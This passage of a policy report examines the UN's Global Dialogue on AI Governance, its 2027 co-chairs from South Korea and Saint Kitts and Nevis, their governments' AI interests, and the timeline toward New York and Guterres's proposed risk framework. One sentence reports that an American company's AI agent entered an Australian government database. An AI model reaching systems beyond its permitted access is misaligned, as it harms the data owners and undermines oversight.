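The American position is also less absolute than it sounds. Kratsios warned about dialogue that might "drift", which implies that he can accept dialogue itself. A year after he dismissed existential risk, his government agreed to talk to its main rival about AI incidents. The United States might therefore accept a short UN text on how to define and report such incidents, if it left each country free to choose its own rules. This is far from certain, because American diplomats called the Dialogue itself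 an overreach in February.

### Does universal membership make the Dialogue more legitimate?

Supporters of the Dialogue argue that its universal membership gives it a legitimacy that smaller groups lack. The main alternatives are all much narrower:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies and other stakeholders | Discussing international cooperation on civilian AI |
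| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Securing supplies of chips, AI technology and minerals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, led by China | Helping developing countries build and govern AI |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing of the most advanced models |
| American-Chinese channel | Two governments | Handling AI incidents |
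| White House accord | The US government and AI companies | Voluntary safety commitments |

Australia's experience is a good argument for the wider forum. An American company's AI agent entered an Australian government database, yet Australia has no place in the American-Chinese channel. Most countries could likewise be harmed by failures in systems they did not build and cannot inspect. The Dialogue is the only arrangement in the table where they can raise this with the United States and China together.

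Every country is invited to the Dialogue, but that does not give it authority over a government that rejects its conclusions. The United States would argue that legitimate rules on AI come from national governments. Countries that support the UN also keep joining smaller groups, presumably because those groups offer what the Dialogue cannot, such as investment or access to chips.

Smaller groups can also agree faster. At their June 2026 summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and supported AI systems suited to children's ages. Three weeks later, governments in Geneva raised many of the same concerns but had no text to adopt. The G7 cannot speak for the countries where most of the world's children live, so the same agreement at the UN would be valuable. Rahman told the General Assembly in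 September that people should judge international cooperation by whether it "changes realities on the ground". Governments that have backed the Dialogue mainly because it includes them may start to judge it that way too.

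## October 2026: the appointment of Cha Ji-hoon and Mutryce Agatha Williams

A few weeks into his presidency of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman chose Cha and Williams as the ambassadors who would have to get these governments to agree on a text. He named them in a letter dated 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Yonhap, South Korea's national news agency, took the news from the UN website on 20 October, and The Korea Herald published Yonhap's report the next morning, Seoul time.

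### What the appointment asks of them

According to the United Nations, Rahman made the appointment "in line with" resolution 79/325, so the co-chairs' duties come from that resolution. In the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij wrote that the added task of holding consultations on common understandings "raises the bar" and that the result would set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes.

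Cha and Williams also have less time to prepare the meeting, with 199 days between their appointment and the opening, 49 fewer than the first pair had. Rahman made his choice two weeks earlier in the autumn than Baerbock had, but the New York session is in May, while the Geneva one was in July.

Neither the UN's page on the Dialogue nor the two press reports give Rahman's reasons for choosing Cha and Williams. Many other pairs of ambassadors would have met the Assembly's criteria on development and gender.

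### Mutryce Agatha Williams

Williams became her country's ambassador to the UN on 15 January 2024, when she presented her credentials to Guterres. She replaced Nerys Dockery, whom the government had recalled the previous September with "immediate effect", according to Caribbean Today's *St. Kitts-Nevis Names Dr. Mutryce Williams as its New Ambassador*.

Williams has a doctorate in public policy from Walden University in the United States, where she specialised in terrorism, mediation and homeland security. As a civil servant, she worked on the country's transition out of sugar manufacturing and coordinated a UNESCO project to reduce youth poverty through heritage and tourism. She also taught politics and was a senior political adviser to the prime minister, Terrance Drew. These details come from *Dr. Mutryce Williams Officially Appointed as St. Kitts and Nevis Permanent Representative* (2024),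 published by the government's information service, SKNIS. Having advised Drew probably helps her get quick decisions from her government.

#### Negotiating texts

Williams's best preparation for the common understandings was co-facilitating talks on strengthening the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main forum for governments on gender equality. Her government announced in May 2025 that she would share the role with Ireland's ambassador, Fergal Mythen (SKNIS, *St. Kitts and Nevis’ Ambassador to the UN Appointed Co-facilitator*, 2025). By mid-October the Economic and Social Council had adopted the resulting resolution by consensus (SKNIS, *St. Kitts and Nevis Ambassador to the United Nations Reflects*, 2025).

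She and Mythen therefore finished a text in less than six months, about as long as she and Cha have before the New York session. But the earlier task was easier, because only 54 governments sit on the Economic and Social Council at a time and the resolution was about how an existing body should work. The common understandings need agreement from governments across the whole UN membership, on a technology over which the United States and China are competing.

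A month later Baerbock also appointed Williams and Cornel Feruță of Romania co-chairs of the Assembly's working group on its own methods. According to the letter of appointment quoted by SKNIS (2025), the group was to review whether members and UN officials had carried out the Assembly's past resolutions on how it works. Those resolutions include the guidelines on how presidents should choose co-chairs, so Williams already knew the rules under which Rahman would later appoint her.

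In August 2026 her government announced that Baerbock had recognised her for "distinguished service and leadership" in this work. The recognition came at a lunch for all the ambassadors who had led major Assembly processes that session, so it is weak evidence of how well she had done. The announcement, SKNIS's *H.E. Dr. Mutryce A. Williams Recognized for Leadership in Advancing the Revitalization* (2026), praises her for guiding consultations and "bridging diverse perspectives", but does not mention any text the group had agreed on.

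Williams also chaired the General Assembly meeting that welcomed President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines on 10 March 2026, when Saint Kitts and Nevis held one of the Assembly's vice-presidencies, according to SKN Pulse's *Saint Kitts and Nevis Ambassador Leads UN General Assembly* (2026). This role was largely ceremonial, unlike persuading governments to change their positions.

#### Technology policy

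The government's 2024 biography of Williams lists no post in technology policy. Her most relevant work since then may be on measuring small countries' vulnerability. In June 2026, she and a consultant, Justin Ram, presented a pilot programme from Saint Kitts and Nevis at a UN retreat in New York, according to *SKN Takes Center Stage at U.N* (2026) by ZIZ, the national broadcaster. The programme produces a profile of a country's vulnerability and resilience that its government can use in long-term planning.

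The retreat was about the multidimensional vulnerability index, a UN measure of how exposed a country is to outside shocks such as storms or a collapse in trade. The index does not directly concern AI, but governments discussing AI capacity-building face a similar problem, because they need a way to compare what countries lack before deciding who should get help first.

### Cha Ji-hoon

Cha had taken part in the UN's discussions on AI before his appointment. At the February 2026 meeting he hosted with diplomats from Kenya and the United Kingdom, he named three principles that should guide the Scientific Panel and the first Dialogue. *Amb. Cha at "Multilateral AI Diplomacy"(2.5)* (2026), from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN, lists them as complementarity, inclusiveness, and a "human-centered and human-rights-based approach". At the UN, complementarity usually means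 that new bodies should add to the work of existing ones and not duplicate it.

Few governments would object to complementarity or inclusiveness, but governments disagreed in Geneva about an approach based on human rights, and the G77's joint statement there left human rights out. Cha has therefore taken a position in a dispute he now has to mediate. Williams may be better placed to raise the subject with the G77, since her country is a member.

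Cha has less of a record than Williams in leading UN negotiations. The UN's list of ambassadors appointed to lead the General Assembly's negotiations and consultations between September 2025 and March 2026 includes Williams but not Cha. As an ambassador, Cha will have argued over the wording of texts on South Korea's behalf, but a co-chair needs to be able to find wording that other governments can accept, even when the co-chair's own government would have preferred something else.

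### How well the two are suited to the job

The two ambassadors have complementary experience. Williams recently took a text from first talks to adoption, and Cha knows the arguments about what the UN should do on AI.

Williams's lack of a technology background matters less than it might seem, because co-chairs can get the science from the Scientific Panel, whose work de Mooij calls a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations. Her training in security and mediation may also help when governments discuss how to respond to AI incidents. But she will need advisers who notice small differences in technical wording, which can have large effects. For example, a sentence about "open" AI could cover only models that anyone can download, or also those whose training data is public.

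The difficulty with Cha is his government's own interest in AI. President Lee Jae Myung's administration wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Many developing countries already think too few countries control the technology, and they might suspect a South Korean co-chair of favouring countries that produce AI over those that mainly buy it. Williams can reject a joint draft, which gives them some protection.

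### The two pairs compared

Both pairs meet the resolution's requirement, but the 2027 countries differ much more in size. Populations in the table are approximate, and the income groups are the World Bank's.

| Session | Country | Chosen as | UN regional group | Population | Income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2026 | El Salvador | Developing country | Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 million | Middle |
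| Geneva, 2026 | Estonia | Developed country | Eastern Europe | 1.4 million | High |
| New York, 2027 | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Developing country | Latin America and the Caribbean | 50,000 | High |
| New York, 2027 | South Korea | Developed country | Asia-Pacific | 52 million | High |

South Korea has about a thousand times as many people as Saint Kitts and Nevis. In the first pair, the developing country was the larger one, and neither was a major producer of AI. South Korea can probably give Cha many more specialists than Saint Kitts and Nevis can give Williams. If his mission writes most of the drafts, other governments may start to see them as South Korean.

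The World Bank counts Saint Kitts and Nevis as a high-income country, but the UN, which has no single income test for development, treats it as a developing country. Small island states argue that average income is a poor guide to their situation because one hurricane can destroy much of a small economy, and this is part of the case for the vulnerability index. Still, both 2027 co-chairs come from high-income countries, and neither government faces shortages on the scale that Malawi's minister described in Geneva.

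#### What two cases can show

The two pairs are alike in ways the resolution did not require. Each has a woman from the developing country and a man from the developed one. Both developing countries are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and neither pair includes a permanent member of the Security Council, such as the United States or China.

Two appointments by two different presidents are too few to establish a custom, and the repeated region could easily be a coincidence. Latin America and the Caribbean has about a quarter of the world's developing countries, Africa about two-fifths, and Asia and the Pacific most of the rest. If presidents picked the developing country at random, they would pick from the same region two years in a row about a third of the time. African governments would have a stronger complaint if a third president also passed them over.

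The absence of the United States and China is easier to explain. Either would struggle to look impartial, and the other would probably object to its appointment. But presidents have not limited the job to countries with little at stake in AI, since South Korea has ambitions in the field.

#### What commentators have inferred

Some coverage has treated the pairings as attempts to bring together different kinds of countries. SDG News' *H.E. Egriselda López and H.E. Rein Tammsaar* praised the first two co-chairs as leaders capable of "bridging different national experiences". EconoTimes introduced the second appointment by writing that the Dialogue aims to include countries at different levels of technological development.

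The appointments are not good evidence that both presidents wanted co-chairs who could bridge differences, though they may well have. Under the resolution's rule on pairing, even a president with no interest in bridging differences would appoint a pair that seemed chosen to do so.

Rahman's campaign promise on guardrails and capacity-building also does little to explain his choice. A co-chair from a country with an AI industry and another from a small island state would suit that plan, but so would most of the other pairs he could have chosen. Williams's success with the resolution on the women's commission is a more specific possible reason, since it had shown that she could lead governments to consensus, but no public statement by Rahman quoted in the coverage connects it to her appointment.

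### How the appointment was presented

The Korean coverage focused mainly on South Korea. The Korea Herald's headline mentioned only the country's "UN envoy," and the article introduced Williams in the second paragraph. The report, by Yonhap, ended by saying South Korea was expected to play "a coordinating role" as it tries to join the top three AI powers. This linked a job that requires impartiality to a national industrial goal, but Yonhap did not attribute the link to Cha or his government.

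In November Edaily went further and said in its headline that South Korea chaired the Dialogue, though the article's opening line correctly called the country a co-chair. The article drew on information from South Korea's UN mission and presented the start of consultations as Cha's work. National media often write about their own diplomats this way, but such headlines could annoy governments that expect the co-chairs to be equals.

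Saint Kitts and Nevis has presented Williams's other UN roles similarly, with more emphasis on the country being heard than on technology. When SKNIS announced Baerbock's recognition of Williams in August, it wrote that Williams's work was reinforcing the country's "voice and leadership" in the multilateral system. After she presided over the Assembly in March, SKN Pulse wrote of the country's "strong presence and leadership" at the UN.

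A successful Dialogue would bring both governments prestige at home, which gives them a reason to put staff and effort into it. The prospect of prestige could also tempt the co-chairs to settle for a vague text that every government can accept, because that would be easier to present as a success than a failed attempt at a more ambitious agreement.

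## What South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis seek from international AI rules

The two governments stand to gain more than prestige. South Korea makes AI chips and software and wants to sell more of them abroad. Saint Kitts and Nevis imports nearly all of its technology and wants help using it. Each would therefore benefit more from some versions of the common understandings than from others.

### South Korea: from the Seoul summit to the AI Basic Act

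South Korea's AI diplomacy began before President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025. In May 2024 his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, led the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series that started at Bletchley Park in England. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set themselves.

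At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. China attended but did not sign, and no Caribbean country signed either text. Cha could use the summit as a precedent if he wants the common understandings to cover safety, but governments that had no part in the Seoul texts may see little reason to build on them.

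South Korea then passed the AI Basic Act. According to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, the act came into force on 22 January 2026 and made the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with comprehensive AI rules. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the law as an attempt to encourage innovation while limiting social harms, such as the use of AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls.

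South Korea's law requires companies to tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for deciding who gets a loan. Companies must also label AI-generated material that people could mistake for reality. The maximum fine for failing to label it is 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The EU's law allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

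Large foreign companies may also need a representative in South Korea. One of the thresholds is an average of a million daily users in the country, according to the International Trade Administration, a US agency that helps American exporters.

The government has so far enforced little of this. The science ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and is delaying most investigations and fines for at least a year. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an analysis from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, cites as its main evidence the ministry's own statement that the delay has an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which the analysis treats as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

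Parliament's first amendment to the law gave several of Lee's new AI initiatives a legal basis but left the penalties unchanged, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes a one-year grace period for fines. The first fines could therefore come shortly before the New York session in May 2027, unless the ministry extends the grace period.

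The law places South Korea somewhere between the EU and the United States. Like the EU, South Korea has binding duties, but its penalties are weak and its government wants companies to grow. A common understanding that people should know when they are dealing with AI would suit South Korean companies, which already have to tell users this at home. Mandatory testing with large fines would go well beyond what Lee's government has been willing to enforce.

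### The aim of becoming a top-three AI power

Lee plans to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers, presumably behind the United States and China, through three "megaprojects", in semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, discussed the plan with American companies, including Apple, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm, in Seoul on 25 November 2026. The discussion covered international standards, among other subjects.

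South Korea's plans include exporting AI. On 24 July 2026, President Lee issued a declaration on AI in San Francisco. According to Ji (2026), in *Lee’s San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub*, it presented South Korea as a place where companies build AI, deploy it quickly and take it into new markets.

Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's advanced memory for AI, but South Korea buys its most powerful AI processors from the American company Nvidia, which agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 of them. South Korea therefore depends on a foreign supplier, though it has far more bargaining power than most buyers.

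In December 2025, South Korea signed the declaration that launched Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chips and minerals. It is less clear whether South Korea has joined the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Joining would be unusual for an American ally, but China is one of the biggest markets for South Korean chips, so Lee's government has good reason to want a text that both the United States and China can accept.

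### Lee's proposals for sharing AI

In September 2025 there was speculation that South Korea would propose a new UN body for AI. *Global AI rules more urgent than new UN body* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Lee considered agreeing on international norms more urgent than creating one. The common understandings fit this preference because they would not create another organisation.

Lee returned to the subject of AI at a series of summits over the next nine months:

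- On 23 September 2025 he told the General Assembly that "AI for All" should become the international community's "new normal", according to Asia Business Daily's *'UN General Assembly Speech' President Lee*. He promised to present an AI initiative at that autumn's summit of Asia-Pacific economies.
- The next day he became the first South Korean president to chair an open debate of the Security Council. He called for "inclusive and human-centric AI" and for governments to work with companies, researchers and civil society, TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite* (2025) reported.
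- On 1 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, he said South Korea would bring about a "Global AI Basic Society" in which everyone could benefit equally from technological progress. The pledge appears in Financial News' *President Lee* (2025).
- On 16 June 2026 he told the G7 summit in Evian, France, that sharing the fruits of AI with all countries was of the "utmost importance", according to Audouin (2026), in *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*.

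The G7 speech was part of a session on sustaining development cooperation as rich countries cut aid. Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were also guests, and the heads of the World Bank and the African Development Bank attended. The session was a good place to make a specific offer to poorer countries. A government in Africa or the Caribbean cannot tell from phrases such as "AI for All" whether South Korea would share chips, models, training or money, or on what terms.

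#### The Global AI Hub

South Korea's most concrete plan is the Global AI Hub, a centre where UN agencies would use AI to work on problems such as climate change, health, food supply and refugees. On 17 March 2026 the science ministry signed a letter of intent in Geneva with six agencies: the UN Development Programme, ITU, and the agencies for labour, migration, health and food aid, according to Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026). A letter of intent records that the parties are willing to cooperate but usually leaves decisions about money and staff for later.

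By 21 May the number of organisations had grown to nine. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok and the organisations announced a joint vision for the hub at a ceremony in Seoul, according to Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*. ITU's secretary-general attended and warned that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities", as ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026) records.

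Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026) reports that South Korean officials and the ruling party said seven countries had competed to host the hub, including the United States, China, Japan and Switzerland. The officials and the party had an interest in making the win look impressive, so other countries might describe the contest differently.

The hub had no site yet in August 2026. The government planned to invite bids from local authorities and choose one by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026). Five development banks, including the World Bank, had reportedly also expressed interest in taking part.

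Cha may therefore be drafting the common understandings while his government is setting up the hub, and the two tasks could easily overlap. The Dialogue's mandate on capacity-building, which the United Nations quoted in the Geneva programme, refers to "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". South Korea could present the hub as one of these. The hub would then find it easier to attract partners and money if the common understandings included a sentence encouraging governments to support such mechanisms.

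### Saint Kitts and Nevis: modest means and modest plans

Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and an economy of roughly $1 billion a year, well under a thousandth of South Korea's. Much of its income comes from tourism and from selling citizenship to foreign investors. The country has no realistic prospect of building an advanced AI model, and even employing a small team of specialists to evaluate other countries' models would be a significant expense.

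In late September 2026, Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, called for developing countries, particularly small island states, to have "a meaningful role" in shaping AI, according to ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Rahman appointed Williams. The speech may be unrelated to the appointment, but Hanley's government now has a larger role in the Dialogue than almost any other small state.

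AI is a fairly small part of the Saint Kitts and Nevis government's domestic plans. Its main programme, the Sustainable Island State Agenda, sets goals for 2040. Prime Minister Terrance Drew described it to the General Assembly in September 2025 as a decision "to script a different future" (Drew, 2025, *UNGA80 General Debate Hon. Dr. Terrance Drew*). His government emphasises investment in renewable energy, water, farming, housing and health.

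The country also has a National Digital Transformation Agenda. The government has brought back a programme to give each pupil a laptop and has supplied schools with tablets, according to SKNIS's *Mrs. Prince-Drew calls for greater investment in digital education and innovation* (2026). In the same November speech, Diani Prince-Drew, the prime minister's wife, praised a robotics association that had led development of a digital health record, and college students who had won regional recognition for using AI to teach people about money. She said devices were not enough without reliable internet, suitable schools and trained teachers.

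At a budget forum in October, Hanley, who is also education minister, named digital services as one of six sectors that could provide jobs, alongside construction and tourism, according to SKNIS's *Preparing young people for tomorrow’s workforce must be a national priority* (2026). He also wanted retraining for adults and better information from employers about the skills they lacked. These plans suggest that Saint Kitts and Nevis would gain more from teachers, internet connections and affordable software than from a supercomputer.

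Saint Kitts and Nevis was not one of the five Latin American members of the G77 that joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and it has little to contribute to a partnership on chips and minerals. It is very unlikely to have joined the Chinese-led organisation, because it has diplomatic relations with Taiwan and none with Beijing. Williams may therefore find it harder than Cha to talk informally with Chinese diplomats, although both work with them at the UN.

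### What Caribbean and other small island states want

Small island developing states hold nearly a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, and 14 of those votes belong to members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM). Williams spoke for CARICOM at a meeting on the 80th anniversary of the UN Charter. She stressed sovereign equality, the principle that every state has the same legal standing whatever its size, and reaffirmed CARICOM's commitment to human rights, according to VON Radio's *St. Kitts and Nevis Delivers CARICOM Address at UN Charter’s 80th Anniversary*. The speech was not about AI, but she could cite it if the G77 resists mentioning human rights in the common understandings.

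Caribbean governments have asked for a say in decisions about AI and for the means to use it. ZNS Bahamas' *Bastian Champions Capacity-Building and SIDs Priorities at UNGA81* (2026) reported that Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamas' minister of innovation, took part in two discussions on technology and resilience in New York on 21 September 2026. He wanted organisers to include small islands in global AI projects "from the outset", according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), and warned that access would mean little if a country could not use and maintain what it received.

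Dennis Zulu, the senior UN official in Jamaica, makes a related argument in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that AI is already affecting public services, schools and disaster preparations in countries whose laws have not caught up. Waiting until a small state has its own AI industry would therefore leave its people unprotected. In November, Barbados made the gap between AI risks and countries' capacity to respond the subject of a summit with Guterres, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

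### Where the two countries' interests meet

Both governments want AI to spread and more people to have the skills to use it. South Korea could train officials and teachers from small islands at little cost, and the trainees might later choose South Korean products. Saint Kitts and Nevis would gain expertise it cannot easily develop at home. Such training also has a good chance of being included in the common understandings, because the United States, China and the G77 all support some form of wider access.

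The two countries might also agree on access to computing power. Saint Kitts and Nevis is so small that building a large data centre would waste money, but its hospitals and colleges could use data centres in other countries. South Korea plans to build data centres and could sell or donate time on them. A regional centre might suit small Caribbean islands better, because they would have more control over it and could share the cost.

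They could also cooperate on safety. South Korea's law provides for an AI safety research institute, whose experts could share test results with governments that have none of their own. Saint Kitts and Nevis would then know more about the systems it buys. South Korean companies would have less to fear from this than from a rule requiring each country to test their products separately.

### An exporter's interests and an importer's

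The two countries are more likely to disagree about what a buyer can demand from a supplier. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries could become permanently dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. This argument applies strongly to small islands, whose governments may have too few technical staff to switch suppliers.

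An AI importer would want the right to take its data back and a share of the benefits when companies train models on that data. It might also want suppliers to transfer technology or train local staff. An exporter would usually prefer to leave these terms to contracts, because strict requirements would raise its costs and might force it to reveal trade secrets. South Korea has not said how far it would go on technology transfer in the Dialogue, but it wants to take AI into new markets, which gives it a clear commercial reason to be cautious.

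Importers also disagree among themselves, which could put Williams in a difficult position. Since 2014, Saint Kitts and Nevis has been too rich for aid to it to count as official development assistance under OECD rules. In September 2026, its ambassador to the Organization of American States, Jacinth Henry-Martin, asked partners to "look beyond per capita income when assessing need", according to SKNVibes' *St. Kitts and Nevis outlines sustainable development push at OAS forum* (2026). She repeated the small islands' argument about outside shocks and added that building resilient infrastructure costs them more per person.

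The same question would come up if governments set priorities for AI capacity-building or created the proposed Global Fund for AI. Help based on income would go mainly to countries such as Malawi. Basing it on vulnerability could include Saint Kitts and Nevis, which would leave less for the poorest countries unless the total grew. Henry-Martin's request is reasonable, especially because much of what she wanted was expertise rather than money. But Williams's government has a direct stake in how the common understandings define need, just as Cha's has in how they describe UN centres.

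### Can a national interest shape the process?

A co-chair can favour a national interest without breaking any rule. Cha might put access ahead of suppliers' obligations in the first draft, or leave the obligations out until another government asked for them. He will also learn from private meetings how far each delegation is willing to compromise, which would be useful to his colleagues at the South Korean mission. If he passed that information on, other governments might never be able to prove it.

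Obvious favouritism towards South Korea's hub would probably fail, because Williams or any government could object to wording that seems to promote it. The countries that reportedly lost the contest to host the hub would notice quickly. Cha also needs an agreement more than any particular wording, since a failed negotiation would damage South Korea's reputation as a mediator.

The 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai is a useful comparison because its president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran the United Arab Emirates' national oil company. Shortly before the conference opened, the BBC reported on leaked documents suggesting that his team planned to use meetings about the conference to promote oil and gas deals, which he denied. The conflict of interest damaged trust in him, but governments still agreed on a text that his industry disliked, calling for a transition away from fossil fuels.

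South Korea's conflict of interest is milder, and Cha does not run a company. He could reduce suspicion further by having another South Korean diplomat present the country's positions and by publishing governments' proposals alongside each draft. Williams could do the same when governments discuss which countries need help most.

Having two co-chairs is a weaker safeguard where their interests are the same. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, and Saint Kitts and Nevis depends on it for most of its tourists, so both ambassadors may hesitate to propose anything Washington strongly opposes. Neither represents one of the poorest countries, so the G77 will have to argue for those countries from the floor.

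## November 2026 to September 2027: what the new co-chairs have begun and must deliver

Governments had their first chance to make such arguments at a consultation that Edaily reported on 22 November 2026. More than 100 people attended, but fewer countries may have taken part, since a mission can send several diplomats.

Cha and Williams held this meeting within 37 days of their appointment, whereas López and Tammsaar had taken 74 days to hold their first consultation. On 12 November Joris de Mooij of the NYU Center on International Cooperation wrote that the co-chairs were still shaping a roadmap for the coming months. The United Nations page on the 2027 session gives its dates and introduces the co-chairs but has no timetable for the consultations. Small missions need a timetable soon, because they may have to bring a specialist from their capital or share one with a neighbour.

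### Guterres's call in Barbados

On 23 November the UN and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society groups attended, according to 谭慧婷's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. At the end, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

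Guterres wanted common terms, comparable tests and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's failures. He did not ask every country to adopt the same rules. He said governments were too often "playing catch-up" with a technology that was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

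The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. These details come from Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

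Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. She probably meant the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, since Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Ranne had an interest in saying so, but if Mottley did mean that appeal, it now has some support outside Europe, which it needs if the G77 is to take it seriously.

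Only governments can negotiate the framework Guterres has called for. The Dialogue is an obvious place to start because they already have instructions to agree on priority areas. They could make managing AI's risks one of these areas and leave the framework for later talks. Guterres's deadline is late November 2027, so governments could use the Compact's review that autumn to start negotiating but would have little time to finish.

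Linking the two projects would be risky for Cha and Williams. Trump had called international control of AI a "globalist scheme" two months earlier, and American diplomats would probably resist the common understandings more strongly if they looked like a first draft of Guterres's framework. The co-chairs would have a better chance with some of the framework's smaller parts, such as common terms and incident reporting. The United States has already agreed to discuss incidents with China.

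Keeping the projects entirely separate would also mean a second negotiation on AI, which would take up diplomats' time in the months when Cha and Williams need them most. Many missions have only one or two people who follow technology.

### The next Secretary-General

Guterres's successor takes office on 1 January 2027. Governments had not yet chosen that person when Guterres spoke in Barbados, but he said he would advise the new Secretary-General that proper control of AI was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

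The successor does not have to follow this advice. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, so the next Secretary-General must be acceptable to both the United States and China. Such a person may speak more cautiously about AI than Guterres has in his last months in office. Supporters of strong safety rules would then lose their best-known advocate, but the UN might find it easier to talk to the Trump administration.

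The new Secretary-General will also take over much of the practical work around the Dialogue. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Dialogue's secretariat, answers to the Secretary-General, who could replace its head or reorganise it just as preparations for May become urgent. It is also unclear whether the new Secretary-General will pursue the proposed Global Fund for AI, which *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) puts at three billion dollars. If the new Secretary-General lets the proposal lapse, the G77 will have less reason to believe that a text on capacity-building would lead to any money.

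### When the Compact's review takes place

Governments decided to hold the review during the General Assembly's 82nd session, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. That session does not open until September 2027, so Tanner and colleagues cannot be right that the review would coincide with the New York session in May.

The review is due between September and December 2027. The wording alone would allow a meeting in 2028, because the 82nd session runs for a year. But governments described the review as a 2027 meeting in a separate agreement on digital development, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. De Mooij gives September, when presidents and ministers are already in New York, and Cha and Williams would be wise to plan for that month.

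Rahman has until September 2027 to appoint the co-facilitators who will lead talks on how the review should work. Schoemaker, who heads digital technology work at a United Nations University research centre, argues that the review's scope may matter more than any vote. A wide review could examine how the UN's work fits with Pax Silica, the Chinese-led organisation and other arrangements outside the UN. Schoemaker thinks a review that only checked progress on the Compact's paragraphs would be accurate but irrelevant to most of what is happening in AI governance.

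The scope of the review directly affects the common understandings. If it is narrow, the review may have no place for an agreement on a subject that the Compact hardly covers, such as AI agents. The co-chairs therefore have good reason to ask Rahman for an early appointment, so that they know what kind of text would fit the review before they finish writing one.

### Two tasks in 199 days

López and Tammsaar had 248 days to prepare a meeting. Cha and Williams have 199, with a text to negotiate as well.

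The table lists known dates and projected ones. The projections assume that Cha and Williams will take each step the same number of days before or after their session as the first co-chairs did.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | New Secretary-General takes office | Fixed |
| 13 January | First meeting with stakeholders | Projection |
| 27 January | Draft note on themes and structure | Projection |
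| 25 February | Deadline for written submissions | Projection |
| 10 March | Invitation to apply as co-leads of thematic discussions | Projection |
| 5 April | Choice of co-leads | Projection |
| 3–4 May | New York session, back-to-back with the UN's forum on science and technology | Fixed |
| 6 July | Co-chairs' summary | Projection |
| September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Expected |
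| 23 November | End of the year that Guterres gave governments for a framework | Guterres's request |

The steps projected for January to April are all preparations for the meeting. The co-chairs would have to negotiate the common understandings at the same time, with the same small staffs. They could save time by keeping the previous co-chairs' format, registration system and method of choosing co-leads, none of which caused much dispute.

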